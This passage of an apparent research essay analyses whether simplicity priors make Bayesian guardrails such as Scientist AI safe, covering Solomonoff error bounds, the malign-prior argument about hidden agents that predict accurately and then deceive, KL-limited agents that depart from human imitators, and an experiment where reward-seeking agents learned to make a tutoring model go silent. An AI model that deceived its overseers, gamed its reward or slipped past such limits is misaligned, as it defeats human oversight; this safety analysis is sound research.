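The treatise regards these probabilities as almost negligible, and their sum over all steps is finite by the Kraft inequality. This is reassuring for ordinary prediction, but if a step takes twelve bits to describe, the probability of a break there is about 1 in 4,096, which is far too high for a catastrophe. A guardrail faces the opposite danger when the world does change at some step, because the shorter theory without the change outweighs the true theory until the change happens, like theory A in the drug example.

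Sometimes no observation distinguishes two theories, because they disagree only about what follows an action that nobody takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs an extreme case for AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under a simplicity prior over environments. For any computable policy, the prior can give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of environments, so its posterior weight never falls. The agent keeps following the policy unless the policy's expected reward drops almost to zero.

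Even unlimited observation can leave the causes of an event undecided. A gene's activity might cause a disease, or the disease might cause the gene's activity, and both theories can match any table of how often the two occur together. They make different predictions about what would happen if a drug silenced the gene. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* argues from this kind of ambiguity for keeping every plausible theory, but the prior still determines how much weight the theory that predicts harm receives.

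In their 2024 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior of the true theory converges to 1 if its prior is above zero. This can happen only if each rival's predictions eventually differ from the true theory's on data that the system receives. Under the theorem's conditions, the true theory has the highest posterior from some point on, but the theorem doesn't bound when that point comes, so a theory with a hidden agent could have a higher posterior until then.

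### Why a bounded total error can include a catastrophe

In 1978 Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of simplicity priors, proved a bound on the errors of a predictor that averages the predictions of all computable theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probability for the next observation and the probability under the true theory. The expected sum of these errors over an infinite future is at most about L × ln 2, where L is the length of the true theory in bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

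The deterministic case shows where the bound comes from. If the predictor gives probability p to what happens next, the update multiplies the true theory's weight by 1/p, because the true theory gave that outcome probability 1. This weight starts at 2 to the power −L or more and can never exceed 1, so the product of all these factors is at most 2 to the power L. The weight at least doubles whenever the predictor gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, so that can happen at most L times. Taking logarithms gives the other form of the bound, in which the total probability that the predictor ever gives to wrong outcomes is at most L × ln 2, or about 693 for a theory of 1,000 bits.

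The predictor's accuracy and the danger described earlier thus have the same source. When a surprising observation arrives, the true theory gains weight, but so does every other theory that predicted the observation, and by the same factor.

A total error of up to 693 still allows a catastrophe. Suppose a guardrail evaluates a million proposed actions and is almost perfectly right about all of them except the release of a pathogen, which it confidently rates as safe. Its total error is about 1, well within the bound. If theories that wrongly predict safety hold 99.9 per cent of the posterior at that point, the outcome will refute them and they cannot cause the same error again, but the pathogen will already have been released.

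The bound also weights all errors equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a version for losses, scaled so that the worst possible loss is 1. If a decision-maker who knew the true theory would lose nothing, one who relies on the Bayesian predictor has a total expected loss of at most 2L × ln 2. If the worst loss is one catastrophe and L is 1,000, the bound allows an expected loss equal to 1,386 catastrophes.

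Waiting until the system has learned a great deal can lower the bound on its future errors. The treatise gives a bound in which the length of the true theory is replaced by the number of extra bits needed to describe it once the past data are known. Its example is a complex image of about a million bits that repeats forever. Before the first showing, the bound on the total error is on the order of a million. After one showing it is tiny, because the true theory now amounts to an instruction to copy the image. But if the future will differ greatly from the past, the bound stays almost as high as it was at the start. Even in the best case, it includes K(n), the number of bits needed to describe how many observations there have been, along with an unknown constant, so it cannot be used to show that the risk is as low as one in a million.

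A trained network adds its own errors. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose average training loss is within η bits of the ideal Bayesian predictor's. The extra prediction error, averaged over theories according to the prior, is at most of order η. But if a particular theory of L bits is true, the extra error can be of order η × 2^L, and they prove that for infinitely many theories no better guarantee is possible.

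Their proof places the errors in cases that rarely appear in training. Suppose an opening sequence of observations has probability 2^−40 under the prior. Replacing the next million predictions after it with coin flips adds at most about a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But if the true theory produces that opening, the system will make all of those useless predictions. Li and Teng propose training more often on the neglected cases. If a family of theories makes up 1 per cent of the training data, the factor for the average error over that family is 100 instead of 2^L. But designers must know which family to include, and the exponential factor still applies to any dangerous case that nobody thought of.

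### The choice of description language

All these lengths depend on the programming language. Any two general-purpose languages can translate each other's programs, so changing the language changes every theory's length by at most a constant c, the length of the longer translator (the invariance theorem). The change may lengthen one theory by c bits and shorten another by c bits, so the odds between them can shift by a factor of up to 4^c. Li and Teng find roughly the same factor for the approximation error. A five-bit translator could cancel a ten-bit advantage for the honest theory, and real translators are far longer.

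*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses two languages to illustrate the problem. In a natural one, a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones. In a "gruesome" one, the second string is simpler. After a run of zeros, the two languages support opposite predictions, and the theory of simplicity priors gives no reason to prefer the natural language.

Defenders reply that the predictions of all such priors converge as data accumulate. This is true in the long run, but *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that invariance is much weaker than agreement on predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that for any short run of data and any finite continuation, some language predicts that continuation. Leike and Hutter add that if the shortest program in a language takes more than m bits, the bound on errors gives no guarantee about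 the first m predictions. And when theories agree on all the data so far, those data do not make different priors' odds between them converge.

Convergence also depends less on simplicity than it may seem. The error bound depends only on the prior weight of the true theory, so any prior that gives every theory some weight has a similar guarantee. *Solomonoff induction* argues on such grounds that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes. The prediction theorems are therefore poor evidence that short theories are safe.

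One could require the chosen language to have a short translator into some standard reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference language.

Bengio's proposal suggests a more practical choice. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* expects human theories to have short descriptions because the system could cite them, as a scientist cites a paper or an encyclopedia entry. With a library of a billion entries, a citation takes about 30 bits. If the true theory is in the library, the largest possible gain falls from 2^1,000 to about a billion. But the library also shortens the description of every dangerous theory that people have written down, and a new honest theory benefits only to the extent that it builds on old ones. Part of the reduction is also only apparent, because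 building background knowledge into the language has nearly the same effect as putting it at the start of the data. The new prior therefore already contains much of the amplification that would otherwise have come later.

### When no theory in the class is true

The limit of 2^L assumes that the prior includes the true theory. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design sets no maximum length for theories to try to ensure this. Bengio's earlier proposal assumes that the class of theories contains a correct one, or at least the best one a human could conceive, and that the data are genuine and not consistently wrong. If a faulty instrument produced the data, the posterior would favour theories that reproduce the fault.

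A class that doesn't contain the exact truth may still be good enough. A coin's chance of landing heads might be a number that no program can compute, but there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* reports a theorem that generalizes this. Whatever the true process is, Solomonoff's predictor does almost as well as any computable predictor, with an extra loss proportional to the length of that predictor's program.

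The theorem covers only the ideal average over all programs. In a narrower class that omits the true theory, the posterior concentrates on whichever theory fits the data best on average, even if it fits poorly. The factor by which a theory's weight can grow is then no longer limited to 2 to the power of the true theory's length, because that limit relies on the true theory to keep the average likelihood up. A dangerous theory that fits better than every benign one can rise from any positive prior to near certainty.

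With enough data, even a small difference in fit can greatly change the relative weight of two theories. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the only available theories put the chance of heads at 39 per cent and 60 per cent. The second is slightly closer to the truth. On average it gains about 0.006 bits on the first with each toss, so after 10,000 tosses it is ahead by about 63 bits and has almost all of the posterior. If the 39 per cent theory were the honest one and had started with a ten-bit advantage, it would have lost that advantage after about 1,600 tosses.

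## Whether a simplicity prior disfavours theories that contain hidden agents

Under a simplicity prior, the odds between theories that fit the data equally well depend only on their lengths. The prior therefore protects against hidden agents if every theory that contains one is much longer than the best honest theory. Bengio and colleagues expect this, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some theories with hidden agents may be shorter than any honest theory.

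### The case for a double penalty

In the 2025 design, the world model consists of many variables, each with only a few direct causes. Bengio and colleagues argue that putting a hidden agent into such a theory would require adding instructions to some of its causal links, and that these instructions would take extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits divide the theory's prior probability by 1,024, and instructions for elaborate scheming would probably take many more than ten.

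They also expect such a theory to fit the data less well. A neural network with limited computing power approximates each theory's predictions. If the theory contains an agent with a long-term plan to take over, working out the plan uses computation that could have gone into predicting the data, so some predictions become less precise. Over many observations even small losses add up, as in the coin example.

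Bengio and colleagues call this a double penalty, but they also want more research on the threat, for which they cite Christiano. The length penalty depends on the premise that a theory with a hidden agent is an honest theory with something added. The arithmetic is right for such theories, but Christiano described a different kind.

### How agents could arise inside a short program

Christiano's 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, is about the simplicity prior over all computer programs, also called the universal or Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out Christiano's argument in more detail. This prior depends only on a program's length, so a 100-bit program is no less probable if it runs for trillions of years.

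Xu begins with an invented variant of the programming language Python, in which every letter and digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. A program of 1,000 letters would then take 10,000 characters. But the variant keeps Python's exec command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python. Writing exec takes 40 characters, so the whole program shrinks to about 1,050. The shortest way to write almost any long program in the variant is therefore to switch to ordinary Python, which bypasses any safety features that the designers built into the variant. In Christiano's argument, the shorter indirect route is to simulate a universe.

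The program starts with simple physical laws. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve, and 2 bytes to specify where to read the program's predictions, for instance from one cell at regular intervals. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

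If the simulation runs long enough, agents may evolve and gradually gain control of much of their universe. They could discover that its laws are simple and conclude that their universe has a lot of weight in a simplicity prior. If someone in another universe makes predictions with such a prior, whoever controls the right cell controls part of those predictions.

The agents might use this influence to further their aims in our universe. Suppose people here rely on the prior to decide which computer program to write and run next. By falsely predicting that a certain program will be harmless, the agents could get people to build something that serves those aims, or perhaps even to recreate the agents here. But a theory that predicts badly loses posterior weight, so the agents would first have to predict correctly. They would simulate universes like ours, work out what data our predictor receives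 and reproduce those data until a decision came up that was worth a false prediction.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then deviates must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. This is close to the length argument in the 2025 paper. Xu replies that the deception adds nothing to the program's length, because the program contains only the laws, the starting pattern and the rule for reading the output. The agents decide for themselves to be accurate first and deceptive later, just as people form plans that aren't written in the laws of physics.

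### Comparing the lengths

An honest theory, too, needs more than the laws of physics. Christiano considers an AI that receives data from a camera. To predict these data from the laws of our universe, the theory must also specify the planet, the device and the encoding. Picking out one camera in the universe takes many bits.

The agents' theory must single out the same camera, because its predictions have to match our data. But the agents can ignore empty space, rocks and cameras that nobody uses for important decisions. Suppose the data streams they care about together get 2^−k of the weight that honest theories give to all data streams. By concentrating on these streams, the agents can give each one 2^k times as much weight, so singling out our camera takes k fewer bits. This saving is called the anthropic update.

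In an invented example, specifying the laws of our universe takes 400 bits and locating the camera takes another 300, while specifying the agents' universe, including the rule for reading its output, takes 100.

| Theory | Length in bits | Odds relative to the honest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Honest theory | 400 + 300 = 700 | – |
| Honest theory with ten bits of agent added | 710 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Agents in another universe, k = 40 | 100 + 700 − 40 = 760 | 1 to 10^18 |
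| Agents in another universe, k = 100 | 100 + 700 − 100 = 700 | 1 to 1 |
| Agents in another universe, k = 150 | 100 + 700 − 150 = 650 | 10^15 to 1 |

The ten-bit calculation of Bengio and colleagues applies only to the second row. The theories in the rows below are not honest theories with additions, so we can't compare their length with the honest theory's by counting the bits needed to describe an agent's goals. The agents' theory is shorter than the honest theory whenever k exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the agents' universe.

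Agents would care mainly about predictors that use a programming language in which the agents' own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion meets this condition, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough for the agents to care about. Together these guesses give a k of about 30 to 40. That is well below the 128 bits that Xu allows for the agents' universe, so on these figures the prior strongly favours the honest theory. Christiano's estimates are more favourable to the agents. He thinks that, among programs that do anything interesting, those with agents who try to control the prior may hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. This is a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits, which a k of 40 would offset.

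Xu also compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes needed to describe the agents' universe with the megabyte or more of information implied by the fact that someone is using this prior for an important decision. But every theory that survives conditioning must account for that information, including theories without hidden agents. The comparison therefore matters only to the extent that agents can account for it in fewer bits.

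An honest theory might get the same saving without agents by including a rule such as "the data come from a sensor that feeds an important prediction". If this rule took fewer than 100 bits to write, the honest theory would again be shorter than the agents' theory in the table, whatever k is. Christiano thinks it would take far more, because the rule has to describe the prior in the prior's own programming language. A universe whose inhabitants work out the rule for themselves could be much easier to describe. His critics doubt this, and nobody has calculated either length.

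### Whether the agents could control the output

In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a 2021 exchange with Christiano, a critic argues that the agents could not know how to send their predictions, because nothing that happens in their universe reveals which events the program copies to its output. Suppose the program has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are then 3^80, or about 10^38, possible output rules. The universe looks the same from inside under all of them, so even a superintelligent agent could only guess.

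Christiano replies that the agents could try many channels at once. They could arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a message, produce collisions of unprecedented energy or build a quadrillion cameras. Most of these efforts would fail, but an honest theory has the same difficulty, because hardly any output rules read one particular camera on Earth. If our physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data would be stored in the magnetization of a piece of hard drive moving through the grid, and a rule for reading it would be very complicated. Agents who understood their physics could put their message where a much simpler rule could read it. Christiano grants that the camera appears earlier in history, when there is less else to read, but he considers this advantage small.

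Christiano has the better argument on this point. Only the theories' relative length matters, so the difficulty of finding the agents' channel helps the honest theory only if the camera is easier to find.

The critic's doubts about the agents' motives are harder to answer. Christiano suggests that a civilization might pursue the project with a probability of only 1 per cent, which would add about 7 bits to the theory's description. The critic answers that sensible agents do not choose their aims at random. If the argument needs several such assumptions, the extra bits add up, and it may eventually be simpler to write the behaviour into the program directly. The deception is also risky for the agents. If they believe that their universe keeps running only because its predictions are correct, a false prediction might end it.

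Xu considers two further reasons why agents might not bother. First, simulating our universe would take resources that they could use for things they value. Xu answers that a civilization with abundant computing power could spread this use of resources over the many universes it hopes to influence. Second, civilizations with opposite aims might cancel each other out. But because weight falls exponentially with description length, one simple universe may outweigh all the others. Even a hundred equally simple civilizations could avoid this by each acting with a probability of 1 per cent.

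The dispute remains open. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* index lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025, among them Charlie Steiner's "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." In the most recent, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the threat more seriously than before, though he still has many reservations. He thinks the universal prior may be exploitable because it ignores the fact that any real predictor runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts. A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail when someone tries to formalize it, and adds that any machine we could build would only approximate the universal prior, so the argument might not apply to such a machine.

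### Penalties for running time

The agents' program counts as short only because the prior ignores its running time. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from the intuition that a system should be able to predict a person in a box without positing aliens. It then considers whether limiting computation would help. One such limit is the speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit.

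Suppose that the agents' universe must run for 10^60 steps before it produces useful predictions. This adds about 199 bits, so in the most favourable case in the table, the total for the agents' theory rises from 650 bits to 849. The honest theory of 700 bits also simulates an entire universe, so if it takes as many steps, its total rises to 899. But a local model of the camera and its surroundings might do better than both. It would be longer, say 750 bits, because it could not derive the surroundings from simple laws. If it ran for only 10^15 steps, that would add about 50 bits, for a total of 800, nearly 50 fewer than the agents' theory.

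The penalty is mild, however, since running a billion times longer adds only 30 bits. Xu warns that the prior might still favour a universe with very fast agents. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that even a fast program may contain a slow one. A fast way to classify images might be to search for a suitable neural network and then run it. Searching for a network that is itself fast could take longer than the faster network would save. The quickest procedure overall might therefore use a network that runs longer than it needs to, and a hidden agent could use the extra time for its own purposes.

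A running-time penalty can also count against true theories. If the only accurate theory of a drug's side effects requires a long simulation of the body, the penalty may favour a quick rule of thumb that overlooks the harm. A strong penalty would then make hidden agents less likely but increase the risk of ordinary errors.

A different remedy is to make the prior unpredictable. Xu suggests using very precise historical data to choose the programming language. Agents elsewhere would then have to simulate our history in great detail to find out whether their universe had a short description in our language, and without that knowledge they would lose much of the saving k. But some civilizations might have enough computing power to run the simulation.

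### Limited inference in Scientist AI

Scientist AI has no explicit penalty for running time, but Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to have a similar effect. To score a theory, a neural network must estimate how probable the theory makes the data. A detailed theory often gives high probability to only a few possible sets of observations, and if the network cannot work out which ones, it will underestimate the theory's likelihood. Suppose a theory gives each of 100 observations a probability of 90 per cent, but the network can only estimate 50 per cent for each. The theory's score will then be about 85 bits too low.

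This is a much stronger defence against Christiano's theory than the ten-bit argument. A network on any computer we could build cannot simulate a universe until life evolves in it and then compute what the inhabitants predict. It therefore could not compute what data the theory implies, and the theory would score little better than coin flips. A theory without hidden agents whose consequences the network could compute would soon be thousands of bits ahead.

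But the defence depends on computing power being scarce. Bengio and colleagues say that more computation makes their system safer because it brings the network closer to the exact posterior. The exact posterior, however, does not penalise theories for the computation they need. As computing power grows, ordinary approximation errors should become rarer, but protection against hidden agents increasingly depends on description length alone. Nobody is close to being able to simulate a universe in which life evolves, so this problem affects the guarantee in the limit, not a system built in the next few years.

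The penalty also applies only to computations that affect the fit to the training data. Bengio and colleagues assume that planning a takeover would compete with prediction for the network's resources. But a theory might make the same predictions as an honest theory in ordinary cases and require the agent's plan only when a question gives the agent an opportunity. If such questions never occur in training, the network never needs to compute the plan, and the theory loses no likelihood. Training on invented questions about high-stakes situations could make the network compute the plan earlier. But most such questions have no observed outcomes, so this training would not necessarily show which theory was wrong.

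### Agents that the system only reasons about

A reviewer of Xu's post argues that a sufficiently capable AI could take agents into account without simulating them in detail. It could study which simple universes tend to produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want. It might then conclude that it is probably in a simulation and adjust its predictions to suit the simulators. The reviewer thinks the threat extends to speed priors and neural networks, because every powerful learner needs some preference for simple explanations. Xu notes that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about the implicit prior of neural networks.

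A theory of this kind takes little computation, but it gives up the main advantage of Christiano's original. If the system cannot run the agents' universe, it cannot derive our data from that universe. The theory must therefore describe our world directly, as an honest theory does, and also describe the simulators and their aims. Bengio and colleagues have this kind of theory in mind, an honest theory with extra bits. With limited computing power, then, a system can evaluate a theory about agents in another universe only if that theory is longer than an honest one.

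The reviewer anticipates part of this reply. A theory with simulators may explain something that a theory without them has to state as a brute fact, and the bits saved could offset those needed to describe the simulators. The main candidate is the AI's own place in the world. If theories have to predict an AI's stream of observations, one without simulators must specify where in the universe that stream is. One with simulators could need fewer bits for this, because simulators would have a reason to choose an important AI. The reviewer concludes that a robust defence probably requires theories that do not refer directly to the AI's own observations.

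### Which steps survive for Scientist AI's prior

Scientist AI's theories already partly meet that condition. Under the 2026 specification by Bengio and colleagues, a theory gives probabilities to statements such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Records of what people said are labelled with source, venue and date. Separate variables identify which statements entered the dataset, and the theory treats these variables as coming from outside the causal model. An honest theory therefore does not need hundreds of bits to locate a camera in a universe governed by fundamental physics. This removes most of the description length that the agents were supposed to save. It appears to be a by-product of the labels, which Bengio and colleagues introduced to keep facts apart from claims.

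The form of the theories offers less protection against hidden agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected the prior to favour sparse causal models with many small mechanisms that people could read. A theory could even contain all the parameters of a large neural network, but only as a last resort, because it would be so long. This preference does not exclude a short mechanism that takes an enormous amount of computation. The 2026 specification allows theories in natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length, so that the class includes every known scientific model. Each variable has finitely many direct causes, but a single mechanism may contain a program that runs an entire universe. Christiano's theory therefore belongs to the class and has a positive prior probability, even if no network could evaluate it.

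The 2026 specification also requires the mechanism behind each future event to be identical to one behind some past event, so a theory cannot attach a new rule to all events after a certain date. But an agent with constant aims satisfies this requirement. It says whatever serves those aims, whether accurate or deceptive, so its behaviour changes while the mechanism stays the same. Xu's reply about deception that nobody wrote into the program therefore still holds, even though the theory Xu describes is unavailable.

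Bengio and colleagues support a broad prior by arguing that few causal mechanisms have the coordinated structure needed for a difficult harmful plan, so such mechanisms should occupy only a small part of the space of theories. This may well be true before the system sees any data, but after conditioning, the relevant quantity is the weight of dangerous theories relative to honest ones that fit equally well. LawZero's 2026 theorem does not settle the question, because it measures a Predictor's errors against the posterior, and a hidden agent within the posterior would cause no such error.

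The more realistic danger for Scientist AI is a hidden agent in our own world. Human records are full of people who lie and organizations that conceal their aims, so any good theory of those records already describes strategic agents, and adding another makes it only slightly more complex. Suppose a theory adds a secret organization that manipulates laboratory results and ensures that the projects it favours turn out well. This theory would wrongly predict that a dangerous project was safe if the organization seemed to favour it. If specifying the organization and its aims takes 30 more bits than the same theory without it, the theory's prior probability is about a billion times lower.

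A small advantage in fit could make up for this. Suppose the dataset contains 100 odd laboratory reports, and the theory with the organization gives each a probability of 50 per cent, while the honest theory gives each 40 per cent. The organization now helps to explain the data, so its theory has a single penalty of 30 bits instead of a double one, and it gains about 32 bits in likelihood over the 100 reports, which puts it slightly ahead. The reports might be odd because of a faulty instrument that no available theory describes.

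People may be able to spot this kind of agent, since the theory would have to describe it. Bengio and colleagues expect an agentic explanation to appear in the Explainer's statements if the system can put it into words, but they concede that the network might also hold beliefs it cannot express. Reviewers also could not simply delete every theory that contains a secret organization, because fraud and propaganda exist, and a system that ruled them out would misjudge evidence that someone had tampered with.

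## Bayesian imitators as base distributions in unfamiliar situations

A machine that learns a base distribution from examples of human behaviour must also predict what people would do in situations unlike those examples, and its predictions there depend on its prior. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator with a simplicity prior over programs. This imitator chooses actions, but like an ideal Scientist AI, it averages over every program that could explain the data.

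In their setting, an AI interacts with its environment through one long sequence of actions and observations. Trusted humans choose the first k actions, where "trusted" means only that they reliably avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear. Each program in the prior is a theory of how the humans choose, and the imitator is the posterior predictive distribution over the next action. An agent then takes over and maximizes a utility function, subject to a limit on how far its behaviour may depart from the imitator's.

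The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent from the imitator. For any sequence of actions, the log ratio is the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the imitator's. The divergence is the average log ratio over the agent's own behaviour, for whichever observations make that average largest. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it has base 2, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Developers often add a KL penalty when they train language models by reward, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out.

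### A switch that past behaviour cannot rule out

The main theorem concerns an event that has never happened and that a short program can recognize, such as the first action likely to send an email to the White House. For every program that models the humans, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts whatever a near-perfect optimizer of the agent's utility function would do. The extra code is Δ bits long and consists of a test for the event, the utility function, a search procedure and a number that determines when the search stops.

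The prior gives each longer program at least 2^−Δ of the weight of the original. Until the event happens, both programs give the same probability to all the data, so this ratio is the same in the posterior. Summed over all programs, those with a switch hold at least 2^−Δ of the posterior. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimizer gives it. The optimizer's divergence from the imitator is then at most Δ bits, however long it runs after the event.

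As an invented example, suppose the test for the event takes 15 bits and everything else takes 25. The imitator then assigns the switch a probability of about one in a trillion, and an agent that makes the switch with certainty adds 40 bits, or 28 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. The agent adds this amount only once. Whenever it takes an action that an optimizer would take and a human would not, the posterior weight of the programs with a switch rises, so the imitator soon assigns high probability to more such actions.

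The proof does not depend on what the humans are like, and the amount of training data, k, does not appear in the bound. More data can only reduce the number of simple events that have yet to happen. Some always remain, because reaching a particular step also counts as an event and some very large numbers have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also wait for such an event, since copying the imitator uses none of its allowance. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

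The theorem concerns the small probability left over after the AI's best guess about what a person would do. It therefore still applies if, as one might object, an AI able to work out what earns reward in a new situation could also guess very well what a person would do there. A better objection is that the theorem shows only that near-optimal behaviour fits within the limit. The paper relies on earlier work on misspecified objectives to support the separate premise that such behaviour would be catastrophic. It also calls the fixed part of Δ small without calculating it.

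### Why a limit on divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's

A quantilizer caps the ratio for every option, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm. Let e be an event's probability under the base distribution and p its probability under the agent. If we merge all outcomes into "event" and "no event", the divergence can only fall, so

KL ≥ p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)).

The sum p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2, and the remaining term, −(1 − p) ln(1 − e), is never negative. Hence

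p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/e),

a classical bound that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses and refines. The table applies it to an event with a base probability of one in a trillion, like the switch in the example.

| Limit on divergence | Bound from the formula | Highest probability an agent can reach | Most a quantilizer with the same divergence can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6% | 4% | 3 in a trillion |
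| 10 nats | 39% | 39% | 1 in 45 million |
| 20 nats | 75% | 74% | 1 in 2,000 |

With a limit of 1 nat, the agent can behave like the base distribution 96 per cent of the time and bring about the event in the other 4 per cent. The ratio of the agent's probability to the base probability is enormous in those cases, but its logarithm is only about 24, and it is weighted by just 4 per cent in the average. An event's rarity under the base distribution therefore gives little protection. If its base probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the quantilizer's cap on its probability falls by a factor of a million, while the bound under a 10-nat limit falls only from 77 to 39 per cent. To keep the probability that the agent brings about the event below one in a million, the limit would have to be about 0.00001 nats for the agent's whole life, which would leave it almost no room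 to improve on the imitator.

A quantilizer that chooses a complete plan from the top thousandth would raise the probability of the switch from one in a trillion to at most one in a billion. Choosing step by step is riskier, because the imitator learns from the agent's own actions. Suppose the optimizer's plan starts with four actions, each of which ordinary models of the humans assign a probability of one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q at one in a thousand may take all four. If it does, the programs with a switch, which predicted those actions with certainty, gain a factor of a trillion over the ordinary models and then hold about half the posterior.

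The weakness of the KL limit is especially serious when the utility function can be wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, some agents can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while doing no more good than the base model. For example, suppose that the base model produces an output with a mistaken reward of 10^18 once in a trillion times. An agent that produces it once in a thousand times has a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from the base model, but an average reward of 10^15. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, and in that case agents under a less restrictive penalty can do a great deal of good.

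The direction of the divergence also matters. Training an imitator makes the humans' divergence from the imitator small, but safety requires the agent's divergence from the humans to be small. If people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent, the humans' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies this imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the humans.

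A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is worse than a limit on KL divergence. It lets an agent move a fixed amount of probability to its favourite action even if that action has zero probability under the base distribution. A finite KL divergence rules out such actions. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, is stricter than KL. With a chi-squared limit of 1, the probability of the one-in-a-trillion event could reach only about one in a million.

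### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that was near the state of the art at the time but is weak by today's standards. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

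The unmodified model also served as the imitator. The agent's network could not exceed a limit of either 10 or 20 nats of divergence over the whole conversation. The researchers had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it either failed to restrain the agent once the agent had found a rewarding strategy or kept it from learning at all. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

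An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. These agents used most of their 20 nats in the first few turns, after which staying silent used very few more. They also removed the blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies. The 10-nat agents moved toward silence too, but could not stay silent as reliably.

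GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 20-nat agents' in 89 per cent of comparisons and over the 10-nat agents' in 85 per cent. It chose the 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents in 82 per cent. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total divergence budget the same, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Halving the divergence per token therefore did not make the agents behave more normally, and the researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence.

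A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a real teacher would stay silent even that often after a student had said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents' behaviour was further from human behaviour than from that of the model that imitates it. This is a judgement about the training data, and nobody counted how often teachers stay silent there.

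The experiment shows that an optimizer can push a real network into a simple, inhuman pattern while staying close to the base model. It does not test whether the best plans for a typical utility function are short, because silence is a short pattern regardless of the reward. The change also occurred without an unprecedented event. A language model tends to continue any pattern in its context, so the first few silences may have made later ones more probable, even without any uncertainty about how people act in new situations. Since the only harm was rudeness, the results give no estimate of how much probability a model leaves on catastrophic behaviour.

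A tight enough limit can stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a heavier KL penalty reduced such exploits to zero in coding tasks that encouraged them. But the model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its level before training, so the penalty had also blocked most of the useful learning.

### Sampling an imitator without optimizing it

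In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the same researchers, later defended imitators that nobody optimizes. They argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. An imitator that did both would be easy to distinguish from a person, but training pushes imitators to be indistinguishable from people.

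This argument is least secure in unfamiliar situations. We have no record of what a person with total power over everyone else would do, so an imitator that somehow acquired such power would have no examples to follow. But it would first have to acquire that power by acting as people do, and people have always failed to acquire it.

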